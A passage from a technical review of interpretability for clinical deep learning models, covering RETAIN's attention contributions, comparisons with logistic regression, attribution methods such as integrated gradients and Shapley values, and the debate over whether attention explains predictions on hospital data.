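|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin disorder | (0.05, 0.25) | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| Dysrhythmia | (0.90, 0.02) | 1.82 | 0.8 | 1.456 |
| Valve disease | (0.72, −0.04) | 1.40 | 0.8 | 1.12 |

The contributions add up to 2.646. Subtracting 1.5 leaves log-odds of 1.146, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.76. Visit 1 has a fifth of the visit weight but supplies less than 3% of the total contribution, so the visit weights alone are a poor guide to how much each visit contributes.

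Deleting dysrhythmia from the record lowers the log-odds by exactly 1.456, and the risk to about 0.42, if the weights stay the same. But the weights are computed from the same codes by recurrent networks, so deleting a code normally changes them. If the visit weights become 0.4 and 0.6 and $\beta$ stays the same, the contribution of skin disorder doubles to 0.14 and that of valve disease falls to 0.84. The log-odds then fall by 1.666 instead of 1.456, and the risk is about 0.37. In a real network $\beta$ would probably change too, and the difference between the two drops could be much larger or go in the other direction.

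A code can affect the prediction even if its contribution is zero. If visit 1 had a fourth code with the embedding (0.5, −1.0), the code's contribution would be zero, because $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5$ cancels $1 \times 0.5 \times 1.0$. But if removing the code shifted the visit weights from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.4 and 0.6, the risk would fall from 0.76 to 0.64.

A code's contribution is therefore the part of the score assigned to it when the attention weights are held fixed, as Choi and colleagues state. A clinician who sees a bar of 1.456 beside "dysrhythmia" may well assume that it shows how the score would change without the code, but finding that out requires deleting the code and running the network again. This problem is part of a wider dispute about whether attention explains predictions. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical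 Predictive Models*, find attention faithful "when leveraged properly".

RETAIN still has two unlabelled hidden states, $g$ and $h$, but they determine the weights instead of the prediction itself. A clinician can therefore see that a visit received a weight of 0.8, but not why.

This also limits how far an expert could correct the model. Setting the embedding column for asthma to zero would be equivalent to deleting the asthma code from every patient's record. The expert couldn't edit the effect of asthma directly, as Caruana's team could with their pneumonia model, because in RETAIN that effect depends on the rest of the patient's history.

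### The heart failure study

Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on the Sutter Health primary care records they had used for *Doctor AI*. They selected 3,884 patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 controls matched by sex, age and location. *Using recurrent neural network models for early detection of heart failure onset*, an earlier paper by Choi, Schuetz and colleagues, reports the same counts and dates the records to between 2000 and 2013. The models received 18 months of diagnosis, drug and procedure codes, merged into 615 groups.

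On the test patients, RETAIN had an AUROC of 0.8705, compared with 0.8706 for a plain recurrent network and 0.7900 for logistic regression. The standard deviation of each figure was about 0.01, so RETAIN and the plain network were indistinguishable. RETAIN took longer to train, needing about 30 passes through the data compared with about 10 for the plain network.

RETAIN was slightly worse than the plain network on a second task, predicting the diagnoses at each patient's next visit. Its top ten predictions included 67.7% of the diagnoses, compared with 69.1% for the plain network.

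Part of the 0.08 gap between RETAIN and logistic regression has nothing to do with time. The logistic regression received only the total count of each code over all the patient's visits. Choi and colleagues gave the same totals to a small neural network without memory, which scored 0.8256. So about 0.036 of the gap came from letting the inputs combine in nonlinear ways, and about 0.045 from using the sequence. A logistic regression whose inputs distinguished recent codes from old ones might have recovered some of that 0.045, but the study did not include one.

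The 18-month window also ended at the date of diagnosis. Doctors usually investigate before they diagnose heart failure, so some of the last codes may reflect their suspicions. Such codes would help every model in the comparison, especially those that use the order of the codes.

### One patient, three versions of the record

Choi and colleagues illustrated the contributions with one test patient who developed heart failure. The early visits were for skin problems, including the removal of a growth. The later visits were for dysrhythmia, valve disease and coronary atherosclerosis (narrowing of the heart's arteries). RETAIN predicted a 24.7% risk of heart failure, with the recent heart codes contributing most and the skin codes little.

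A cardiologist would find this explanation plausible, but the researchers picked the patient, and a single case can't show how often the contributions look this sensible. A doctor also couldn't quote the 24.7% to the patient as a risk, because the study was designed so that about 12% of the people in it had heart failure, far more than in an ordinary primary care population.

The researchers then fed the same visits to RETAIN in reverse order, so that the heart problems came first and the skin problems last. The predicted risk fell to 9.0%, and the heart codes' contributions were smaller but still positive. This change shows that RETAIN uses the order of events, since a logistic regression that uses only total counts would give both versions the same risk. But an ordinary recurrent network would normally respond to the order too, and the test provides little evidence about whether the contributions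 are faithful.

The third version restored the original order and added antiarrhythmics and anticoagulants, two kinds of drug that doctors use to treat dysrhythmia, from day 219 onwards. The predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7%. The drugs had negative contributions, and the contributions of dysrhythmia and valve disease at the last visit also shrank. The codes for these two conditions had not changed, so their contributions must have shrunk because the network recomputed its attention weights.

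The experiment shows how the network's prediction changes when researchers edit a patient's record, not how the patient's risk would change with different treatment. It therefore doesn't support Choi and colleagues' suggestion that proper medication can help reduce the patient's risk of heart failure. The prediction is based on patterns in other people's records, and the patients who took these drugs differed in many ways from those who did not. For example, they may have had a cardiologist or come to the clinic more reliably. Doctors also avoid several antiarrhythmic drugs in patients whose hearts already pump weakly, because the drugs can make heart failure worse. A prescription could then be a sign of a stronger heart, and the network would predict a lower risk even if the drug did nothing or did harm. This is the same problem as the low predicted risk for asthmatic patients with pneumonia.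 To learn whether the drugs help, researchers would need a randomised trial, or an observational study that carefully accounts for who receives them.

### A better-equipped logistic regression

Other researchers have since compared RETAIN with logistic regressions that had better inputs. Kodialam, Boiarsky and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Contextual Clinical Prediction with Reverse Distillation*, used insurance records of 121,593 older Americans. For each of about 37,000 codes, they recorded whether it had appeared in each of five periods before the prediction date, choosing the periods from a list that ranged from the last 15 days to the patient's whole history. Logistic regression could then treat a recent stroke differently from an old one. They also added a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero.

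Suttaket, Vardhan and Kok (2024), in *Interpretable Predictive Models for Healthcare via Rational Logistic Regression*, ran a similar comparison on MIMIC-III and on records of about 190,000 patients with type 2 diabetes. Their logistic regression used summaries of each input, such as its minimum, maximum, average and standard deviation. The AUROCs from the three studies were:

| Data and outcome | Logistic regression | RETAIN |
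|---|---|---|
| Sutter Health, heart failure (total counts only) | 0.790 | 0.871 |
| US insurer, death | 0.834 | 0.822 |
| US insurer, surgery | 0.792 | 0.798 |
| US insurer, admission to hospital | 0.731 | 0.725 |
| MIMIC-III, death during the stay | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| MIMIC-III, death within 24 hours | 0.870 | 0.876 |
| Diabetes patients, eye complications | 0.688 | 0.681 |
| Diabetes patients, stroke | 0.725 | 0.724 |

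RETAIN has a large advantage only in the first row, where logistic regression had no information about timing. The rows also differ in outcomes and patients, so the weak baseline may not be the only reason the advantage is larger there. For stroke, RETAIN did better than its AUROC suggests, with an AUPRC of 0.249 compared with 0.148 for logistic regression. For death during an intensive care stay, logistic regression had the higher AUPRC, at 0.472 compared with 0.451 for RETAIN.

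Logistic regression clearly beat RETAIN in one more experiment. Suttaket and colleagues cut the MIMIC-III training data for predicting death during a hospital stay from 14,681 stays to 720, of which 94 ended in death. Logistic regression then had an AUROC of 0.8305 and RETAIN 0.7856. This result matters for a hospital that wants to train a model on a few hundred of its own patients, but the two models were about equal when trained on all the data.

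### Chains of logistic regressions

Suttaket and colleagues also criticized RETAIN's explanations. RETAIN can highlight two findings on Monday and two on Tuesday, but it doesn't show which of Monday's findings is linked to which of Tuesday's. The researchers designed rational logistic regression to learn patterns in which one finding follows another.

Each pattern is a chain of states that the patient's record moves along. At each time step, the record can stay in its current state or move to the next one. A small logistic regression computes a weight between 0 and 1 for each option from the measurements at that step. The record can also skip to the next state without using up a time step, with a weight that doesn't depend on the patient. The score of a route through the states is the product of its weights, and the score of the pattern is the score of its best route.

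With two states and one time step, and no skipping, the score is $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, which is ordinary logistic regression. Longer chains multiply several of these together. Take an invented pattern with three states, in which the first move responds to low blood pressure and the second to slow breathing. A patient's blood pressure falls in the first hour, and their breathing slows in the third. Without skipping, there are three routes to the end:

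| Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move (0.9) | Move (0.2) | Stay (0.7) | 0.13 |
| Move (0.9) | Stay (0.8) | Move (0.9) | 0.65 |
| Stay (0.5) | Move (0.3) | Move (0.9) | 0.14 |

The pattern scores 0.65, and the winning route shows which hours matched it. A final neural network with one or two layers combines all the patterns' scores into a prediction.

In one MIMIC-III patient who died, the most important pattern tracked scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness that runs from 15 down to 3. The patient scored 4 at hours 376 and 377, and 3 at hour 380. The counter then did not advance for 18 hours, until the record showed a total of 3 again, along with the lowest possible scores for movement and speech. RETAIN could have highlighted these measurements but would not have linked them into a single decline.

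Suttaket and colleagues ranked the patterns by setting each one's score to zero and measuring how much the prediction changed. This is equivalent to deleting the pattern, because the other patterns' scores do not depend on it. In RETAIN, however, deleting a code can change the weights on the remaining codes.

The restrictions that make the patterns readable also limit what they can represent. A pattern tracks only how far along the chain the patient has got, so it can't keep a running total. Because only the best route counts towards the score, a patient who goes through the same decline three times scores no higher than one who goes through it once.

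The full model is also much harder to read than the examples. To predict death within 24 hours, it used 90 patterns, and to predict death during the stay, it used some patterns with 50 states. Every move between states is a logistic regression on 76 inputs, or 57,153 for the diabetes patients, and the examples show only the most influential inputs. The researchers compared the patterns with medical knowledge themselves and did not test them with clinicians. One example plausibly links eye complications to age, high creatinine and a history of diabetes, but every patient in that dataset had diabetes, so the history of diabetes may reflect how long ago a doctor recorded it.

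Rational logistic regression had the highest AUROC and AUPRC of the four models on all four tasks when trained on the full data. For stroke, its AUPRC was 0.340, compared with 0.249 for RETAIN. Its lead in predicting death during the stay was small and not statistically significant.

### One hidden number for each measurement

In an ordinary GRU, every entry of the new hidden state can depend on every input and on every entry of the old state. In *Interpretable Additive Recurrent Neural Networks For Multivariate Clinical Time Series*, Rahman, Chang and Rubin (2021) removed all the connections between different measurements and gave each measurement one hidden number. The hidden number for heart rate depends only on heart rate and on its own past values, so it can be labelled "heart rate".

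Measurements also go out of date. After a new reading, the hidden number $h_t$ drifts back towards a baseline $\mu_t$ at a learned rate:

$$\hat{h}_t = \mu_t + (h_t - \mu_t)\,e^{-\gamma_t}$$

Here $\gamma_t$ grows with the time since the last reading. If $h_t$ is 0.8, the baseline is 0.2 and $\gamma_t$ is 0.7, the hidden number has fallen halfway back, to 0.5. The model learned a fast decay for heart rate, so readings from many hours ago count for little. The log-odds of the outcome is then a weighted sum with one term per measurement:

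$$b + \sum_d W^d\,\hat{h}^d_t$$

Clinicians can plot each term against the measurement or follow it over time. If a term has the wrong sign, they can reverse its weight $W^d$, which is close to what Caruana's team could do with asthma. However, the equations allow the baseline and decay rate of one measurement to depend on the others. The model is fully additive, and its labels are strictly correct, only if its designers remove those connections as well.

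The researchers tested the network on intensive care records from 54 American hospitals. It used six hours of data to predict whether a patient would need circulatory support, such as fluids or drugs that raise blood pressure. The additive network had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.860 for GRU-D, a recurrent network that allows interactions. Boosted decision trees scored 0.848 and logistic regression 0.797. Rahman and colleagues found no difference between the models on a second task, predicting death in 4,000 intensive care patients.

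The additive network cannot represent interactions between measurements. A fast pulse might mean one thing when blood pressure is normal and another when it is low, but the network can only add the two effects. This limitation probably mattered less in this study than it would elsewhere, because the inputs included the shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure. Clinicians had already worked out the most useful interaction, so the network could use it as a single measurement, and it became one of the model's strongest predictors.

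Rahman and colleagues also left flags for missing tests out of the network, arguing that such flags reflect how worried the staff are and may not carry over to another hospital. But the timing of tests still affects the prediction a little, because the decay depends on when staff last took a reading.

The experiment by Rahman and colleagues shows that an additive network can match an unrestricted network of the same small size. To keep the models comparable, they limited the other recurrent networks to one hidden number per input as well. A larger network might have made better use of interactions, so their claim that the results "refute the myth" of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is too strong.

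### Whether readable models predict less well

Newer comparisons, mostly of models other than RETAIN, have not shown that readable models lose a consistent amount of accuracy. Aslam, Chapman and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction*, trained models on the primary care records of 570,125 older patients in the UK to predict emergency admissions over the next year. On held-out patients, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.733, compared with 0.702 for a deep network that used the timing of events. In cross-validation the deep network was slightly better, at 0.712 compared with 0.705, so the order of events may have made little difference to accuracy.

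The deep network's predicted risks also did not match how often admissions happened. Its calibration slope was 0.39, compared with 0.82 for logistic regression. The ideal slope is 1, and lower values mean the predictions are too extreme. Poor calibration matters to doctors who act on the stated risk and not just on a ranking.

Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025), in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, counted each patient's diagnoses and drugs in two periods, the past year and everything earlier. Models using these counts generally beat a pretrained transformer on eight prediction tasks and were slightly ahead of a system built from large language models. But the models were boosted trees and TabPFN, a pretrained network for tables, and clinicians can't read either one the way they can read a logistic regression. The results show that simple inputs can be enough, but don't establish the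 same for simple models.

Some complex models do predict better than simpler ones. In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026), a transformer predicted hospital deaths in MIMIC-IV with an AUROC of 0.911 and an AUPRC of 0.281, compared with 0.868 and 0.235 for boosted trees. A hospital with enough data to train such a model would give up some predictive performance by choosing a simpler one. Kodialam and colleagues also beat their own logistic regression by training a transformer first to imitate its predictions and then on what happened to the patients. The AUROC for death rose from 0.834 to 0.856. A recurrent network trained the same way reached 0.855.

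RETAIN is still a common baseline, and not every recent test ranks it as low as Du and colleagues do. In *PyHealth 2.0* (2026), an open-source toolkit for clinical models, RETAIN scored 0.725 for predicting death in MIMIC-IV, and a transformer scored 0.711. Both scores are far below the 0.911 above, which suggests that the choice of patients, inputs and training matters more than the choice between these two designs.

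These results support testing a well-built logistic regression before anything more complex, but they don't establish that it will predict better or be easy to read. Kodialam and colleagues trained penalised logistic regressions that had 106 non-zero terms for death, 1,009 for hospital admission and 2,000 for surgery. A clinician could check 106 terms in an afternoon, but probably not 2,000. RETAIN's list for a single patient is usually much shorter, but each code's contribution changes from one patient to the next, so a clinician would have to check each patient's list separately.

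## Do the highlighted inputs drive the prediction? Attribution methods tested on hospital data

RETAIN's contribution scores depend on its design, so a hospital that already has an ordinary LSTM or transformer can't use them. Attribution methods are meant for such trained models. They score each entry in a patient's record by how much it contributed to the prediction. Most compare the model's prediction for the patient with its predictions for altered records, and differ mainly in what the altered records contain.

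### Scoring the inputs of a trained model

Occlusion is the simplest method. Researchers replace part of the record with a fixed value, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. Resta, Monreale and Bacciu (2021), in *Occlusion-Based Explanations in Deep Recurrent Models for Biomedical Signals*, used it on networks that estimate blood pressure from an electrocardiogram (ECG) and a fingertip light sensor. They blanked out each whole signal to see how much the networks relied on it, then one short window at a time to find the most influential stretches.

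Integrated gradients is based on the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline record $r$ to the patient's record $x$ and averages the gradient along the way. The score of input $i$ is

$$s_i = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 g_i\big(r + \alpha(x - r)\big)\,d\alpha$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the model's output $F$ with respect to input $i$, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient. The scores add up exactly to $F(x) - F(r)$, the difference between the predictions for the patient and the baseline.

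An invented risk score with two inputs shows how this works. Let $p$ be how far a patient's pulse is above normal and $b$ how far blood pressure is below normal, and let the score be $F = p + pb^2$. The score is 0 at the baseline, where $p = 0$ and $b = 0$, and 20 for the patient, who has $p = 2$ and $b = 3$. On the line between them, the inputs are $2\alpha$ and $3\alpha$. The gradient for pulse is $1 + b^2 = 1 + 9\alpha^2$, which averages 4, so pulse receives 2 × 4 = 8 points. The gradient for blood pressure is $2pb = 12\alpha^2$, which also averages 4, so blood pressure receives 3 × 4 = 12.

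Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The method starts with the baseline, adds the patient's real values one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. It then averages each value's changes over every possible order. In the example, if pulse is added first, it contributes 2 points, and blood pressure then contributes 18. If blood pressure is added first, it contributes nothing, and pulse then contributes 20. The averages are 11 for pulse and 9 for blood pressure.

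| Method | Pulse | Blood pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| Integrated gradients | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Shapley values | 11 | 9 | 20 |

Occlusion counts the joint effect of the two inputs twice. The other two methods both divide the 20 points exactly, but they rank the inputs differently because they use different rules for sharing out an interaction, not because either is wrong. Even for a function this simple, "Blood pressure was the main factor" can therefore be true under one method and false under another.

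For a set $N$ of $n$ inputs, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where $f(S)$ is the output when the model has only the inputs in $S$. The number of subsets doubles with each additional input and passes a million at 20. Three days of hourly readings for 13 variables make 936 inputs, so an exact calculation is out of the question.

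KernelSHAP estimates the values by sampling. It switches off random subsets of the inputs, runs the model on each altered record and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. The coefficients are the scores. A record with $k$ of its $n$ inputs switched on gets the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

With ten inputs, KernelSHAP gives a record that keeps only one input a weight of 0.1 and a record that keeps five a weight of about 0.0014. LIME fits the same kind of regression but gives more weight to altered records that resemble the patient's, using a rule of thumb to measure resemblance. Fan and colleagues note that LIME would recover exact Shapley values if it used KernelSHAP's weights and no penalty on the coefficients.

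Shapley methods often compare the patient with the average of other patients. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Real-Time Clinical Decision Support Based on Recurrent Neural Networks*, for a network that predicted acute kidney injury from seven days of hospital data. A patient's scores therefore depend on who else is in the dataset, so mildly impaired kidneys would count for less in a hospital with many kidney patients. The researchers also averaged the scores over the seven days, which moved fixed characteristics up the ranking. Pulse, white blood cell count and the use of diuretics became more important as the day of the prediction approached, but this change isn't visible in the averages.

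Two other methods were made for data that arrive over time. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, introduced FIT, which scores a new observation by how much of a change in the prediction it can explain. Suppose a patient's predicted risk was 10% an hour ago and is 40% now, after new readings of blood pressure, pulse and temperature. To score the blood pressure, FIT keeps that reading, treats the other new ones as unobserved and fills them in with values that the patient's history makes likely. Say the risk then comes out at 30%. The score is

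$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{now}}\,\|\,p_{\text{before}}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{now}}\,\|\,p_{\text{partial}})$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two predicted distributions are. Here that is 0.31 − 0.02 = 0.29, so the blood pressure reading accounts for nearly all of the change. FIT's comparison is with a plausible version of the same patient, which requires a second model to generate the missing values.

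Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) developed Dynamask in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*. It learns a number between 0 and 1 for every variable at every time step, where 1 keeps the measurement and 0 replaces it with an average of the same variable's values at other times. It looks for the smallest set of unchanged measurements that keeps the prediction roughly the same. *Multimodal Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Early Prediction of Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance* (2024) describes a version that averages only earlier values, which compares the patient with one whose recent changes have been smoothed out. This suits the Toronto clinicians, who wanted to see what had changed. But if a patient's creatinine has been high all week, replacing today's value with the average leaves it high, so Dynamask would give it little importance even if the model relied on it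 heavily.

### Why a medical record has no neutral baseline

All these scores depend on the baseline the patient is compared with. Suppose the patient in the two-input example has had low blood pressure for years, so a sensible baseline has a normal pulse but the same low pressure. Integrated gradients then assigns all 20 points to pulse and none to blood pressure.

Researchers often use a baseline of zeros. In a list of diagnosis codes, zeros describe a person with no recorded illness. In intensive care data, a zero may stand for an average value or for a test nobody ordered. A missing test isn't neutral, because doctors order fewer tests when they are less worried.

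A normal result can also be associated with high risk. *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019) describes a patient whose tidal volume, the amount of air in each breath, was 500 ml. This is normal, but it was associated with a high risk of death. Staff generally measure tidal volume only in patients on a ventilator. Even among these patients, 500 ml was a bad sign, because doctors more often set a fixed volume, commonly 500 ml, for the most serious cases.

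The choice of replacement value can change the ranking of inputs. When Resta and colleagues replaced a signal with zeros, one of their recurrent networks seemed to rely slightly more on the ECG than on the fingertip sensor. Its average error on the validation data rose from 14.90 to 17.42 without the ECG and to 17.32 without the sensor. When they used the dataset's mean value instead, the order reversed, with an error of 16.97 without the ECG and 18.05 without the sensor. On the test data, the sensor mattered more with either replacement.

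Hardt and colleagues had a narrower question, which made the baseline easier to choose. They wanted to explain why a patient's predicted risk of death had risen since a doctor last checked on them, so their baseline replaced each later reading with the last one before that visit. If the doctor came at 1:30 pm and the patient's temperature was 99°F at noon, 100.1 at 1 pm, 100.2 at 2 pm and 100.9 at 3 pm, the baseline would be 99, 100.1, 100.1 and 100.1. It includes the same tests at the same times as the real record, so integrated gradients gives no credit to the decision to order a test, even if the network relies on that decision.

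The test used MIMIC-III data and an LSTM that read one laboratory result or vital sign at a time. An intensive care doctor and two medical students reviewed 40 alerts and judged whether each highlighted result indicated that the patient had deteriorated. The reviewers agreed with 57% of the top three results from integrated gradients, compared with 33% for attention weights, 31% for plain gradients and 24% for random choices. In one patient with suspected sepsis, integrated gradients selected a diastolic blood pressure that had fallen from 72 to 55. The new value was not low enough to require emergency action by itself, but it was a marked drop for this patient.

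The reviewers rated how plausible the explanations looked. Odds ratios, which the researchers calculated from the records without using the network, scored 52%, about as well as integrated gradients. A method that doesn't use the network can't explain what the network does, even if the inputs it selects look sensible. Hardt and colleagues also generated the alerts with a separate model, and they warn that the explanations may not be faithful to that model.

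### Fading gradients and highlighted hours

Gradients have another weakness in recurrent networks. An early measurement affects the final prediction through every hidden state in between, so its gradient is a product with one factor per time step. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed that over long sequences in an LSTM, each factor is roughly

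$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \approx o_t \circ (1 - \tanh^2(c_t)) \circ f_t$$

where $o_t$ is the output gate, $f_t$ is the forget gate and $c_t$ is the internal memory. None of the three terms can exceed 1, so the product usually shrinks. If each factor is 0.9, a measurement from 24 hours ago keeps 8% of its gradient, and one from 48 hours ago keeps 0.6%.

The researchers tested this with artificial data that had 100 variables and 100 time steps. Everything was random noise except for one block, where they added 1 for examples of one class and subtracted 1 for the other. When the block was in steps 30 to 70, an LSTM classified 98.6% of examples correctly, so it must have used the block. But the saliency map, which shows the gradient's size for each input, highlighted only the last few steps. Its overlap with the block was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1.

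When the block was in the first 30 steps, the map again failed to highlight it, but the LSTM was right only 53.4% of the time. This is weak evidence about saliency maps, because the network had barely learned to use the block. The result for the middle block is much stronger evidence. A gradient measures the response to a tiny change, and it can be close to zero for data that the network needs to predict correctly.

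Ismail and colleagues modified the LSTM so that each step could draw directly on earlier inputs. This raised the overlap for the middle block to 0.124, the best result among the designs they tested but still low. The method also requires training a new network, so it can't explain one already in use.

In their next, broader study, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) created 70 artificial datasets in which they knew which variables were informative and when. They compared gradient methods, occlusion, Shapley sampling and other methods on LSTMs, convolutional networks and transformers, and reported results for models that were more than 95% accurate.

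The methods generally found the right time steps, but not the right variables. If one variable was important at a time step, nearly all the others at that step received high scores too. In a hospital, a method might correctly highlight 3 am, when a patient's creatinine jumped, but also highlight the sodium, pulse and temperature recorded then, so a doctor couldn't tell which measurement mattered. With LSTMs, deleting the highlighted inputs didn't clearly reduce accuracy more than deleting random ones.

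Fading gradients can't fully explain the problem, since methods that don't use gradients had it too. The maps were much better when the researchers used a single variable or treated the whole series as an image, so it seems to come from combining many variables with many time steps. The researchers say the exact mathematical mechanism is still an open question.

They also proposed a fix that scores time steps and variables separately. It masks each time step in turn and measures how much the whole saliency map changes. For the time steps that matter, it does the same for each variable, then multiplies the two scores. For gradients in a convolutional network, this raised the AUPRC for finding informative inputs from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another. The maps were still poor, and they took much longer to compute.

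These datasets were simpler than hospital records. For example, their variables were independent of each other, whereas creatinine and urea usually rise together. Such correlations probably wouldn't make the right variable easier to find.

### The dispute over attention

Attention weights need no baseline, and the model computes them anyway, but Jain and Wallace (2019) found in *Attention is not Explanation* that they often don't show what a prediction depends on. The paper tested LSTMs that read text in both directions and applied attention to the hidden states. Two of the tasks used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. One was to detect whether a patient had a diabetes code, and the other was to tell whether a patient's anaemia was chronic or acute.

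They first checked whether attention agreed with other measures of importance. They ranked the words in each summary by attention weight, by gradient and by how much deleting the word changed the prediction. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For patients with diabetes, attention had a correlation of 0.38 with each of the other two measures. For anaemia, the correlations were between 0.42 and 0.44.

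Replacing the LSTM with a simple layer that processed each word separately raised the correlation with gradients to 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia. This suggests that much of the mismatch comes from the LSTM's hidden states, which mix each word with the words around it. RETAIN avoids this mixing by applying its weights to single visits.

The summaries averaged about 2,000 words, most of them irrelevant, and the arbitrary ranking of irrelevant words lowers τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that gradients and deletion generally agreed with each other more than either did with attention, despite the same noise.

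They then changed only the attention weights. Randomly shuffling them often made little difference to the prediction, even when one word had received most of the attention. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01, and often found them. If a network would give the same answer while attending to completely different words, it is misleading to say that it gave that answer because of the words it attended to.

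Patients with diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the attention weights for these patients changed the predictions substantially, and it was hard to find very different weights that preserved the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words reveal the diagnosis, so the network has to attend to them.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to how Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each patient separately, without using the part of the network that normally computes them, and had not shown that any trained network would produce those weights.

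Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether each task needed attention by making all the weights equal and measuring the change in F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. On two news tasks, the F1 score fell by less than 0.01, so altering the weights there could never have revealed much. It fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia, which makes the medical tasks a better test. When they retrained the network from eight random starting points, the attention weights for patients without diabetes varied a lot between runs, so it is less surprising that Jain and Wallace could find alternative weights.

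Next, they trained a full network to reproduce the original's predictions while attending to different words. On both medical tasks, the new network matched the original's F1 score and nearly all its predictions, although its attention differed from the original's by more than half the possible maximum on their measure.

Finally, they tested whether the weights contained useful information about the words. They gave the weights to a simple network that saw each word without its context, and measured how well it could make the diagnosis. For the last row of the table, they used an imitating network they had pushed further from the original.

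| Source of the weights | Diabetes (F1) | Anaemia (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| All words equal | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The LSTM's weights were clearly the most useful for diabetes, so they were not arbitrary, but the alternative weights worked just as well for anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the anaemia result partly to the data, in which a few words indicate the answer, and partly to the alternative weights being closer to the originals than in the other tasks.

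The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that their results should give pause to anyone looking for the "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention weights. However, the imitating network is weak evidence against faithfulness, because it is a different network, and two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different words. The shuffling experiment is more relevant to a clinician, because it keeps the network fixed and shows that its prediction may hardly depend on where the attention goes. So although a large weight often marks an informative word, it doesn't establish that the prediction for this patient would change without that word.

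*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that researchers who want faithful scores for inputs should use saliency methods, which exist for that purpose, instead of attention. In the same month, Ismail and colleagues published their benchmark of saliency methods, which cast doubt on this advice for time series.

### The 2026 benchmark on MIMIC-IV

In March 2026, Fan and colleagues compared the main attribution methods using diagnosis codes and laboratory results from MIMIC-IV, a set of hospital data. They trained three models for each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). The models were StageNet, which is a recurrent network; StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to StageNet; and a transformer.

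They tested six methods: integrated gradients, KernelSHAP, LIME, DeepLIFT, GIM and Chefer, which they named after its lead author. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input and sends the differences back through the network in a single pass. GIM adjusts the gradients because parts of a transformer can compensate for one another. Chefer combines attention weights with gradients. It needs attention layers, so they could test it on only six of the nine combinations. As a baseline, they also highlighted inputs at random.

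Fan and colleagues scored the methods by removing inputs and measuring the drop in predicted probability. Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing the inputs that a method ranks as important, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after removing the inputs ranked as unimportant, so lower is better. Suppose a model predicts a 60% risk, which falls to 20% without the important inputs and to 55% without the unimportant ones. Comprehensiveness is then 0.40 and sufficiency is 0.05. They combined the two as comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency), which here gives 0.38.

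Each cell in the table shows how often the method in the row beat the method in the column, on about 1,000 randomly chosen samples. Each pair of methods appears once.

| | Integrated gradients | KernelSHAP | GIM | DeepLIFT | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer | 4/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 |
| Integrated gradients | | 7/9 | 8/9 | 8/9 | 9/9 | 9/9 |
| KernelSHAP | | | 6/9 | 6/9 | 7/9 | 9/9 |
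| GIM | | | | 5/9 | 5/9 | 7/9 |
| DeepLIFT | | | | | 5/9 | 6/9 |
| LIME | | | | | | 6/9 |

LIME and DeepLIFT each did worse than random highlighting in three of the nine combinations, and GIM did worse in two. A clinician could not tell this from the explanation alone. DeepLIFT did worse than random only on models with attention. Fan and colleagues suspect that its layer-by-layer calculation goes wrong when other parts of the model compensate for a change in attention.

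Integrated gradients beat the random baseline every time and was the most reliable choice for StageNet, the only model without attention. Chefer did best on the other two models. Its lead over integrated gradients is less certain, because if the two methods were equally good, Chefer would still win at least four out of six comparisons about a third of the time. Chefer's poor results came from the transformer that predicted length of stay, which was right only 24% of the time, compared with 58% or 59% for the other models.

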